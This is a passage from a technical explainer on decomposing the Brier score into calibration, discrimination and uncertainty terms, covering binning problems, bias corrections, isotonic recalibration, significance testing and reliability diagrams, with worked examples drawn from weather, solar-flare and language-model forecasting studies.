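Here x̄ is the average forecast, Var(x) is the variance of the forecasts, and Cov(x, y) is their covariance with the outcomes. For B, the terms add up to 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.01 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.25. For the reversed B, the covariance is −0.08 and the total is 0.57. A negative covariance is a good reason to first check how the researcher coded the outcomes. This version doesn't need groups either, but it doesn't isolate how much recalibration would lower the score, so it only supplements Murphy's terms.

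### Why bins break the identity

A and B use only three different probabilities between them. A language model may state dozens, and its token probabilities may rarely repeat. If no value repeats, each group contains one case, and its observed share is 0 or 1. REL then equals the whole Brier score and RES equals UNC. The identity still holds, but any such forecaster appears to discriminate perfectly.

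Researchers therefore group similar probabilities into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare each bin's average forecast with the share of its events that occurred. This makes the shares steadier, but the first step of the derivation fails because the forecasts inside a bin are no longer equal.

The mean squared error in a bin is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. When all the forecasts are equal, errors vary only because outcomes do. When the forecasts differ, the variance of x − y is the variance of the outcomes, plus the variance of the forecasts, minus twice their covariance. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed in 2008 that these additions restore the exact identity:

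BS = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV = (1/n) Σₖ Σⱼ (xₖⱼ − x̄ₖ)²

WBC = (2/n) Σₖ Σⱼ (xₖⱼ − x̄ₖ)(yₖⱼ − ȳₖ)

The index j runs over the cases in bin k, and x̄ₖ is the bin's average forecast, which also replaces xₖ in REL. WBV, the within-bin variance, measures how much forecasts differ inside the bins. WBC, the within-bin covariance, is positive if forecasts in a bin tend to be higher for cases where the event happened. Both are zero when all the forecasts in each bin are the same.

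B's corrected forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 have a Brier score of 0.20. If they all go in one bin from 0 to 1, the average forecast and the share of events are both 0.4, so REL and RES are zero and the three terms sum to 0.24. Adding WBV (0.04) and subtracting WBC (0.08) gives the correct 0.20. Nobody would use such a wide bin in practice, but narrower bins can lose information in the same way.

Grouping forecasts into bins can make the three-term sum differ substantially from the Brier score. Stephenson and colleagues analysed 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, and with few bins the three-term sum was as much as 25% too high. The within-bin terms were still substantial with five bins.

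Researchers disagree about where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to the discrimination term, because relabelling the forecasts one for one can't easily remove them. They call the result generalized resolution, RES − WBV + WBC, and found that it changed much less with bin width than RES did. Siegert instead puts the extra terms in REL, by computing it as the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones. For B's corrected forecasts in one bin, that REL would be 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, which means that recalibrating them by bin made them worse. In such a case Siegert keeps the original forecasts, so REL is 0 and RES is 0.04, the same as the generalized resolution.

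One can also round every forecast to its bin's average. The three terms then add up exactly to the score of the rounded forecasts rather than the original ones. That is the right score if users see only the rounded numbers, as with the European seasonal forecasts that Stephenson and colleagues mention, which come in seven categories. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a version of the identity that replaces bins with isotonic regression, the subject of the next section.

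### Checking that the terms add up

Because the identity is exact, readers can check a published decomposition by computing REL − RES + UNC, which should equal the Brier score apart from rounding and any within-bin terms. When there are no within-bin terms, a quicker check is that RES must be at least UNC minus the Brier score, since REL can't be negative.

The decomposition by Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* fails both checks. They asked four models for probabilities on prediction-market questions that had closed in 2023 and 2024, and told the models to use their memory of an event if they really had one, so the scores measure recall at least as much as foresight. The first four columns below come from the paper's appendix, and the last two are calculated from them.

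| Model | Brier score | UNC | REL | RES | REL − RES + UNC | RES needed without within-bin terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1017 | 0.2110 | 0.0102 | 0.0031 | 0.2181 | 0.1195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.1406 | 0.2110 | 0.0239 | 0.0052 | 0.2297 | 0.0943 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0877 | 0.2110 | 0.0080 | 0.0042 | 0.2148 | 0.1313 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0816 | 0.2132 | 0.0075 | 0.0022 | 0.2185 | 0.1391 |

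For Opus 4.7 the terms sum to 0.2181, more than twice the reported score. Rounding to four decimal places could explain a difference of at most 0.0002. The reported score is 0.1093 lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate. Without within-bin terms, RES would therefore have to be at least 0.1093, and about 0.12 given the reported REL, but the reported RES is 0.0031. Within-bin terms could explain the gap only if WBV − WBC were about −0.116, and the table has no column for them. The other three rows have similar gaps.

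The mismatch swaps the best and worst models. Sonnet 4.6 discriminates best and GPT-5.5 worst by the reported RES, but the RES values needed to balance each row put GPT-5.5 first and Sonnet 4.6 last. One can't tell from the arithmetic which of the reported numbers is responsible, so the RES column is unsafe to use until someone recomputes it from the individual forecasts. The mismatch doesn't affect the main regressions of Bhaskara and colleagues, which don't use the decomposition's terms.

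Passing the check doesn't guarantee a good decomposition, because the within-bin terms can cancel. For Siegert's forecasts of whether each of 27 European summers would be warmer than the one before, sorted into five bins, the three terms missed the exact total by only 0.00007, although WBV and WBC were each about forty times that size. The problem is worse when B's original forecasts are put in one wide bin. WBV and WBC are both 0.16, so they cancel and the three terms sum to exactly 0.25. But REL is 0.01 and RES is 0, the same as for A, so the decomposition shows none of B's discrimination.

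## Estimating the parts from a limited record

Murphy's identity describes one record exactly, but a record is only a sample of a forecaster's work. If B answered another 100 questions of the same kind, the event rates in its two groups would probably not be exactly 20% and 60% again. REL and RES are averages of squared gaps, so they count these chance differences as miscalibration and discrimination.

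### How chance inflates REL and RES

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 200 forecasts, using ten probabilities evenly spaced from 0.15 to 0.85 and giving each one 20 times. When it forecasts xₖ, the event has that chance of happening, but the share of events among 20 cases varies around xₖ with variance xₖ(1 − xₖ)/20. The average of xₖ(1 − xₖ) over the ten groups is 0.2, so the average expected squared gap between the share and the forecast is 0.2/20 = 0.01. The forecaster's true REL is therefore zero, but the expected value of the REL computed from its record is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points in every group.

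In general, if a calibrated forecaster's n cases fall into K groups with an average outcome variance of v̄, then

E[REL] = K v̄ / n

On average, doubling the number of groups doubles the false miscalibration, and making the record ten times as long cuts it to a tenth. Individual records vary, and about one calibrated forecaster in twenty would have a REL above 0.018 on 200 forecasts like these.

The same noise pushes the observed shares further from the base rate, which raises RES by nearly as much.

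| Term | True value | Expected value with 200 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| REL | 0 | 0.010 |
| RES | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| UNC | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The errors cancel, so the Brier score is right on average even though its parts are not. But reading UNC − RES as the score after recalibration would give 0.19, an improvement of 0.01, even though the forecaster has no miscalibration to correct. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes the general problem that terms computed from a record overstate how good the score could be after recalibration.

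### The correction by Ferro and Fricker

The noise in each group's share depends on the variance of its outcomes, which the record itself can estimate. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, use this to remove most of the bias. Let

vₖ = ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ) · nₖ/(nₖ − 1)

be the estimated outcome variance in group k. The corrected terms are

REL′ = REL − (1/n) Σ vₖ

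RES′ = RES − (1/n) Σ vₖ + ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

UNC′ = UNC + ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

The corrected parts still add up to the Brier score, because the corrections cancel. For B, the sum of the vₖ divided by n is 0.004, so REL falls from 0.050 to 0.046 and RES from 0.040 to 0.038. A's REL falls from 0.010 to 0.008 and its RES stays at zero. With only one or two groups of 50 or more questions, the correction makes little difference. In the example with ten groups of 20, it would remove all of the expected REL.

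RES can be too low as well as too high. If a forecaster separates events from non-events perfectly, the outcomes within its groups don't vary, so RES equals UNC, which is slightly too low in a finite record.

Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition of this kind can be completely unbiased. One obstacle is that the formula divides by nₖ − 1, so it can't estimate the variance in a group with a single case. A calibrated forecaster's REL′ averages about zero, so it is often negative, although a true REL never is. The corrected terms also vary more from record to record than the uncorrected ones. Even so, the correction matters for testing calibration. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests that use the uncorrected squared error reject well-calibrated models too often.

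### Expected calibration error and its bins

Machine-learning papers usually report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of REL. It averages the absolute gaps rather than the squared ones:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |x̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Here x̄ₖ is the average forecast in bin k. A's ECE is 0.10. B's is 0.20, the average of gaps of 0.10 in its lower group and 0.30 in its upper group. ECE is easy to read because it is in percentage points, but it has the same upward bias as REL. The calibrated forecaster with 200 forecasts would have an ECE of about 8 points. With 350 cases, the size of JudgeBench, it would still be about 6 points if the forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, and less if they clustered in a few. DeepSeek-R1's 7-point errors in the earlier comparison may therefore include a lot of noise.

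*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that it can lead a developer to choose the wrong recalibration method.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all of B's forecasts go in one bin, the average forecast is 0.5 and the event happened 40% of the time, so B's ECE halves to 0.10. It falls because underprediction in the low forecasts cancels some of the overprediction in the high ones. Merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged, while moving their edges can raise or lower it.

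The choice of bins matters more for language models because they often state the same few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) recomputed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with different numbers of bins. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. Most of the stated confidences were 90, 95 or 100, so a small change in the bin edges could move a large share of the answers into another bin. When a model uses so few values, it is simpler to group the answers by stated confidence, as in Murphy's original method.

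That doesn't work for token probabilities, which rarely repeat. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* recommends bins with equal numbers of cases, since equal-width bins can be nearly empty. Somebody still has to choose the number of bins, and Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a 2022 review warning that an arbitrary choice "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not.

Estimating the squared calibration error requires some assumption about how the true event rate varies with the forecast. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that without assumptions, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the right answer, however long the record. If every forecast value occurs only once, the record holds a single outcome for each, and the true event rate could jump up and down between neighbouring values undetected.

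### Pooling neighbours until the curve stops falling

The mildest plausible assumption is that events are at least as likely when the forecast is higher. Isotonic regression uses only this. It finds the non-decreasing curve from forecasts to outcomes with the smallest squared error, and the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm computes it in a few steps:

1. Sort the cases by stated probability, and treat each distinct probability as a group with its own share of events.
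2. Find two neighbouring groups where the share falls as the forecast rises.
3. Merge them and give both their combined share.
4. Repeat until no share is lower than the one before it.

In the CORP method (short for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based"), Dimitriadis and colleagues use the resulting curve as both the reliability diagram and the recalibrated forecast. For example, if forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the outcome falls only from the second case to the third, so the algorithm merges those two and gives each a value of 0.5.

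| Forecast | Outcome | After PAV | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.152 | 0.100 |

The three components are differences between mean scores, an idea that Dimitriadis and colleagues take from Siegert. The constant forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24.

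MCB = original score − recalibrated score = 0.152 − 0.100 = 0.052

DSC = base-rate score − recalibrated score = 0.240 − 0.100 = 0.140

UNC = base-rate score = 0.240

MCB and DSC replace REL and RES, and MCB − DSC + UNC equals the Brier score of 0.152 exactly, with no within-bin terms. With one case per group, Murphy's method would have given a REL of 0.152 and a RES of 0.24, the maximum. The two methods agree for A and B, as they always do on the Brier score when the observed share never falls as the stated probability rises.

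Five cases are far too few to estimate the parts reliably. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, their expected Brier score would have been 0.168, the average of x(1 − x). The actual score was better, so the MCB of 0.052 is no evidence of miscalibration.

Dimitriadis and colleagues developed the method because of cases like their 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger. For one forecasting system, changing from 9 equal-width bins to 10 or 11 produced drastically different reliability diagrams. PAV requires no choice of bins. Each flat stretch of its curve is a bin, and the height of the stretch is the share of events in that bin.

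The Niamey forecasts also show what we can learn from the components beyond the overall score. The European weather centre's ensemble runs a weather model 52 times and counts how many runs produce rain. It scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Its MCB was 0.066 and its DSC was 0.044, so recalibrating its forecasts would have lowered its score to 0.200. A statistically adjusted version of the same ensemble scored 0.232. The adjustment cut MCB to 0.018, but DSC was also lower, at 0.030. With 86 days of forecasts, a difference in DSC that small could easily be chance.

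### Four solar-flare forecasters

A larger record comes from a contest to predict whether a solar flare of class C1.0 or stronger, which includes fairly small flares, would occur the next day. Dimitriadis and colleagues used the 577 days in 2016 and 2017 for which nine systems had all made forecasts. Such flares occurred on 30.3% of those days, so UNC is 0.211. The last column, UNC − DSC, is the score of the recalibrated forecasts.

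| System | Source | Brier score | MCB | DSC | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| SIDC | Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| ASSA | Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| MCSTAT | Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

NOAA is best on every measure. MCSTAT comes last by Brier score, behind ASSA. ASSA's probabilities are about as well calibrated as NOAA's, but they separate flare days from quiet days only half as well. MCSTAT separates them almost exactly as well as SIDC does, but its probabilities are too high. Correcting them would move MCSTAT well ahead of ASSA and level with SIDC, while recalibrating ASSA would improve it little. A buyer who could recalibrate the forecasts should therefore prefer MCSTAT to ASSA,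 despite its worse Brier score.

With many competitors, a plot is easier to read than a table. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each forecaster as a point, with MCB on the horizontal axis and DSC on the vertical axis. The base-rate forecast is at the origin. Since the score is UNC + MCB − DSC, forecasters with equal scores lie on the same rising diagonal, and those above the diagonal through the origin beat the base rate. The best forecasters are at the upper left. A, at (0.01, 0), and B, at (0.05, 0.04), have equal scores and lie just below the diagonal through the origin. Perfect recalibration moves a point left to the vertical axis, so it would put B well above that diagonal and A at the origin.

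The same paper also plots up to 169 forecasts from a contest to predict which of 1,103 American families would face eviction. The organizers' benchmark models clustered near the origin, with good calibration but little discrimination. Many teams beat them, but only slightly. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) adds two features to the plot for Australian thunderstorm forecasts. One is a line for the long-term local frequency of storms, which a forecaster could have known in advance, unlike the base rate of the test period. The other is a cross through a point to show the uncertainty of MCB and DSC.

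### For and against isotonic fitting

CORP's main attraction is that two people with the same record get the same answer. Its components are exact and never negative. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, its curve was closer to the true event rates than any binned alternative at every sample size tested. The method also works for forecasts of quantities. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) applies it to predictions of butterfly numbers. The curve can also be used to recalibrate forecasts, and *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that fitting it to fresh outcomes controls the corrected forecasts' ECE as the sample grows. Platt scaling, a popular alternative that fits an S-shaped curve, has no such guarantee.

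One objection to PAV is that the true event rate may sometimes fall as the forecast rises. Suppose an AI judge gives 0.5 whenever it can't follow an answer, and only 10% of those answers are correct, while 40% of the answers it gives 0.4 are correct. PAV would merge the two groups, so information that the judge does provide would disappear from DSC and show up as miscalibration. Reversed forecasts are an extreme case. When B's two probabilities are swapped, RES stays at 0.04, but PAV merges everything into a constant 0.4, giving an MCB of 0.33 and a DSC of zero. That result is defensible because users who take the forecasts at face value get no help from them. But someone looking for a coding error would want to see the 0.04, so it is worth checking the raw share of events at each frequently used forecast value before running PAV.

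The more serious objection is that the curve is fitted to the same outcomes used to score it. In the five-case example, two outcomes were enough to turn 0.7 into 1. MCB therefore tends to be too high, like REL. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) measured the effect in an example about insurance premiums where the true miscalibration was 1.2274. The difference between mean scores gave 1.2591, only slightly too high. A second formula, which would give the same answer in an unlimited sample, gave 0.9934. Overfitting makes up a small part of the estimated miscalibration when a forecaster is badly miscalibrated, as here, but it can make up most of the estimate when the forecaster is nearly calibrated.

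Loveday and colleagues accept the overlap because the decomposition diagnoses past forecasts, but they say that testing a correction for future use needs separate data. Others prefer to avoid the overlap even for diagnosis. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) uses cross-fitting, which divides the record into several parts and corrects each part with a curve learned from the others. This replaces one bias with another, because a curve learned from limited data recovers only some of the possible improvement. The estimate of miscalibration is now too low on average, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out.

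*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) recommends replacing the isotonic curve with a straight line, because overfitting can invalidate statistical tests when the forecasts are close to calibrated. A line has only two numbers to fit. For B, the line is 0.15 + 0.5x, which turns 0.1 into 0.2 and 0.9 into 0.6, so the components are the same as with the isotonic curve. If the true relation is curved, however, a line misses part of the miscalibration. For a record of a few hundred forecasts, both versions are quick to compute, and a large gap between them may mean that the isotonic curve is fitting noise.

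### Testing whether the miscalibration is real

Consistency bands show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance. To make them, an analyst keeps the stated probabilities, simulates new outcomes by drawing a 1 with probability x for each forecast x, and reruns PAV. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the band at each forecast value covers the middle 90% of the simulated curves. Where the real curve leaves the band, chance alone probably doesn't explain the deviation.

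If A's forecasts of 0.5 on 100 questions were calibrated, between 42 and 58 events would usually follow. The actual number was 40, just outside this band, and a 95% band would have included it. B's lower group had 10 events, also just outside its band of 2 to 9. Its upper group had 30, far below its band of 41 to 48, so B's overconfidence in that group is the only error in either record that is clearly real. In the solar-flare data, NOAA and ASSA stayed mostly within their bands, while SIDC and MCSTAT fell well below theirs.

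The simulated records also show how large MCB would be for a calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities, so the observed MCB can be tested against them. Confidence bands, by contrast, surround the estimated curve instead of the diagonal and show where the true event rates might lie.

Halving the typical error in the curve takes four times as many cases if the model uses a small set of probabilities, and about eight times as many if nearly every forecast is different.

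### Resampling whole questions

Both kinds of band assume that the cases are independent, but the cases in an AI forecaster's record often aren't. The test in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used 322 questions at five dates each, for 1,610 forecasts. All five forecasts on a question share one outcome. If their errors were nearly identical, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

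A bootstrap can allow for this by resampling questions instead of rows. Each repetition draws 322 questions at random with replacement, keeps all five forecasts each time a question comes up, and recomputes the whole decomposition, including the isotonic fit. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for DSC or the Brier score. The consistency simulation is a better test for miscalibration, because MCB is almost always positive in every bootstrap resample, even for a calibrated forecaster.

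Resampling should keep dependent forecasts together. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) covers nine families of questions, each with translations, repeats and several candidate brands. It rightly resamples whole families, although nine families can give only a rough interval. Loveday and colleagues resample blocks of neighbouring places and days because one storm affects many of them.

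### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

The standard error of a Brier score is often larger than the differences people care about. The expert forecasters in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) had a standard error of 0.019 on 157 questions. If a second group had the same standard error on separate questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.027, and an advantage of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

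When both forecasters answer the same questions, one can subtract their scores question by question and study the differences. A surprising outcome then hurts both and largely cancels. Let the two forecasts be b and p, and let the event happen with probability q. The difference between their squared errors has variance

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

so it depends on how much they disagree. If they differ by 0.15 on evenly balanced questions, the standard error on 157 questions is 0.012, less than half the unpaired figure. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* each comparison of two models takes this form, with a bootstrap interval for the mean difference.

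Pairing helps little when forecasters disagree strongly. A and B have identical scores on 100 questions, but the standard error of their difference is 0.037, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.07. Either one could have a large advantage over the other.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use the variance formula to calculate how many forecasts an AI agent needs to show that it beats a prediction market. They assume evenly balanced questions, a typical difference of 0.15 between the agent and the market price, and independent outcomes. They also assume a one-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real advantage 80% of the time. The required number is then

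n ≈ 0.139 / (advantage)²

| True Brier advantage over the market | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.05 | 56 |

Detecting an advantage of 0.02 therefore takes about 350 forecasts, or about 440 with a two-sided test. It would take more if some questions shared a cause, such as an election, and fewer if the questions were more lopsided. In the paper's simulation, three invented agents had smaller advantages over the market, of 0.003 to 0.005, and none was statistically significant over about 350 forecasts.

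The size of the possible advantage depends on the size of the disagreement, however. If an agent differs from the market by 0.15 and its own probabilities are exactly right, its expected advantage is 0.15², or 0.0225. An advantage of 0.02 thus requires an agent whose probabilities are almost exactly right whenever it disagrees with the market by that much. An agent whose probabilities are exactly right but differ from the market by only 0.05 has an expected advantage of 0.0025, and would need about 2,500 independent questions to demonstrate it.

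## Finding the kind of miscalibration and testing a correction

A consistency band can show that B's forecasts of 0.9 are too high, but choosing a correction requires knowing how the errors vary across the whole range of probabilities, which a reliability diagram shows.

### Reading a reliability diagram

The diagram plots the share of events that happened against the stated probability, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the probabilities were too high for SIDC and MCSTAT, two of the four solar-flare systems.

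| Fault | Shape of the curve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too high overall | Below the diagonal by a similar amount throughout | Events given 0.3 and 0.7 happen 20% and 60% of the time |
| Too extreme | Flatter than the diagonal | Events given 0.1 and 0.9 happen 30% and 70% of the time |
| Too timid | Steeper than the diagonal | Events given 0.4 and 0.6 happen 20% and 80% of the time |
| Wrong in one region | On the diagonal except for one stretch | Only the events given 0.9 happen too rarely |

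B's forecasts are too high overall and too extreme. The line through its two points has a slope of 0.5, compared with 1 for the diagonal, and crosses the diagonal at 0.3. A has only one point, which is too low on the diagram but can't define a slope.

The slope of a reliability curve describes miscalibration more precisely than words like "underconfident". Strommen, MacRae and Christensen studied seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters. Meteorologists often call these forecasts underconfident, but different measures of confidence can conflict. The researchers show that the problem is equivalent to a reliability curve with a slope above 1.

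"Overconfident" is ambiguous for judges too. If B were a judge and we recorded its confidence in each verdict, the diagram would show a single point at 0.9 confidence and 70% accuracy. It would not show B's tendency to overpredict the event.

A histogram under the diagram shows how often the forecaster used each probability. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, advises less trust in the diagram at probabilities with few forecasts. It also treats a U-shaped histogram, with most forecasts near 0 or 1, as a reason for more confidence in the model, but B's histogram has that shape and B is badly overconfident. The histogram shows only how extreme the forecasts are, so one needs the curve to see whether they are justified. The same is true of a histogram that peaks in the middle, which means that the forecaster is too timid if the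 curve is steeper than the diagonal, or that the forecaster has little information and reports this honestly if the curve lies on the diagonal.

### Measuring bias and exaggeration

The covariance decomposition by Yates, which can reveal reversed forecasts, also puts numbers on these patterns. For B it gives

BS = UNC + (x̄ − ȳ)² + Var(x) − 2 Cov(x, y)

 = 0.24 + 0.01 + 0.16 − 2(0.08) = 0.25

The second term is the squared difference between the average forecast (0.5) and the base rate (0.4). Yates associates this term with "calibration-in-the-large". Merkle and Hartman note that it is often close to zero because the difference between the averages is squared. Here, a bias of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score.

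B's forecasts are all 0.4 away from their average, so Var(x) is 0.16. The covariance measures how much the forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. B's average forecast was 0.70 for events and 0.37 for non-events, and the covariance is this gap of one-third times UNC, which is 0.08. A's forecasts never vary, so the last two terms of its score are zero and the score is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25.

Spreading forecasts out raises the score through their variance and lowers it through their covariance with outcomes. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance equals the covariance. B's variance is twice its covariance, so its forecasts are spread twice as widely as they should be. Yates also calculates the "excess" variance above the minimum needed for the observed covariance, but this doesn't measure miscalibration. The minimum assumes that the forecaster gives all events one probability and all non-events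 another, which requires perfect discrimination. Even B's corrected forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 have an excess variance of 0.033.

Combining Yates's terms with Murphy's splits REL into three parts. Let b be Cov(x, y)/Var(x), the slope of the best straight line from forecasts to outcomes. Then

REL = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (1 − b)² Var(x) + R

where R is the average squared distance between the observed shares and that line. B's slope is 0.5, so its REL of 0.05 consists of 0.01 from overall bias and 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 from exaggeration. R is zero because a line always fits two points exactly. That line, 0.15 + 0.5x, removes both faults.

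R matters when the miscalibration is confined to one part of the scale. Suppose a judge uses 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often and is calibrated except at 0.9, where 70% of the answers are correct. Its REL is 0.008, made up of 0.0016 from bias, 0.0032 from slope and 0.0032 from R. The best line would leave R uncorrected and change the judge's accurate 0.7 to 0.62, so this judge needs a correction that changes only the top of its scale.

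### Four corrections

The simplest correction shifts every forecast by the same amount, so that the average equals the base rate. For B that means subtracting 0.1.

Two other methods work with log odds, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which are zero at a probability of 0.5. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a number T and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. Platt scaling can also shift them:

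corrected log odds = a · logit(x) + c

A value of a below 1 corrects exaggeration, a value above 1 corrects timidity, and c moves all the forecasts up or down. For B, the best values are a = 0.41 and c = −0.49. Unlike a shift or a straight line, Platt scaling can't produce a probability outside 0 to 1.

Isotonic regression, which also estimates MCB, is the most flexible of the four. It can correct miscalibration in one range of forecasts without changing the others.

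More flexible corrections add more error because they fit more numbers, and every number learned from past outcomes contains some chance error. On new questions, each fitted number adds roughly v̄/n to the Brier score, where n is the number of past outcomes and v̄ is their average variance within groups, about 0.2 in these examples. A correction therefore helps only if it removes more miscalibration than the error it adds. The last column of the table shows the number of past outcomes at which the two are equal, assuming REL is 0.005 (a typical gap of seven percentage points) and the method can remove all of it.

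| Correction | Fitted numbers | Fault it removes | B's 0.1 and 0.9 become | B's score | Outcomes to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.25 | – |
| Shift | 1 | Overall bias | 0 and 0.8 | 0.24 | 40 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Too extreme or too timid | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Both of the above | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Isotonic regression | One per step of the curve | Any, if event rates never fall as forecasts rise | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 400 for ten steps |

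Temperature scaling corrects most of B's miscalibration but can't help A, because it leaves forecasts of 0.5 unchanged. The shift helps A as much as any method can. It helps B less, and it makes B's lower group worse, because it changes B's forecasts of 0.1 to 0 for events that happened 20% of the time.

The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression can make little difference to real forecasts when the model has a simple fault. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), both methods reduced the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.129, and ECE fell from 0.104 to less than 0.04. The chance that an event received a higher probability than a non-event stayed at about 0.72, as expected from corrections that keep the forecasts in order.

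In other comparisons, one method or the other did slightly better. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which corrects the confidence that models express in words, found Platt scaling consistently better than temperature scaling and isotonic regression. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), isotonic regression scored 0.0756 and Platt scaling 0.0757 on 4,974 questions forecast without language models, a difference too small to guide the choice between them.

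### Separating bias from the rest of the score

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, turn the idea of successive corrections into a decomposition with four terms:

score = adjustment loss + post-adjustment calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Adjustment loss is the improvement in score from making the average forecast equal the base rate. Post-adjustment calibration loss is the miscalibration that remains. Under the Brier score, B's adjustment loss is 0.01 and its post-adjustment calibration loss is 0.04. Kull and Flach separate the two because adjustment loss is easier to remove. Removing it requires only the forecasts and the base rate, whereas calibration requires knowing the outcome for each forecast.

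The right adjustment depends on the score. Kull and Flach prove that shifting the probabilities always lowers the Brier score, unless the average is already right. But the same shift can raise the log score. It would make B's log score infinite, since B would give a probability of 0 to ten events that happened. For the log score they multiply every forecast's odds by a constant instead. Multiplying B's odds by 0.36 gives forecasts of about 0.04 and 0.76, which also average 0.4. The guarantee requires the true base rate, however, and an estimate from a small sample could introduce more error than it removes. (A later section applies a similar change of odds when the base rate differs between two records.)

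The last two terms, grouping loss and irreducible loss, add up to the 0.20 that B would score after perfect recalibration. Grouping loss comes from giving the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. Irreducible loss is what would remain if the forecaster used all the information about each case as well as possible.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 questions were about politics and 50 were about economics, that 10 of the political events and 30 of the economic ones happened, and that B gave 0.1 to every political question and 0.9 to every economic one. If topic is the only information available, the decomposition is as follows.

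| Forecaster | Adjustment loss | Post-adjustment calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

B's forecasts differed between the topics in the right direction but by too much, while A gave the same forecast for both. Changing A's 0.5 to 0.4 would put its single point on the diagonal, but its forecasts would still be 20 percentage points too high for politics and 20 too low for economics. These errors cancel in the average, so only separate diagrams for the two topics would show them.

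Correcting A separately by topic would give 0.2 for politics and 0.6 for economics, the same as B's corrected forecasts. This improves discrimination because the correction uses information that A's probabilities don't contain.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so a record of forecasts and outcomes isn't enough to separate grouping loss from irreducible loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, suggest replacing the true probabilities with those of a powerful reference model. The accuracy of the split then depends on the accuracy of that model.

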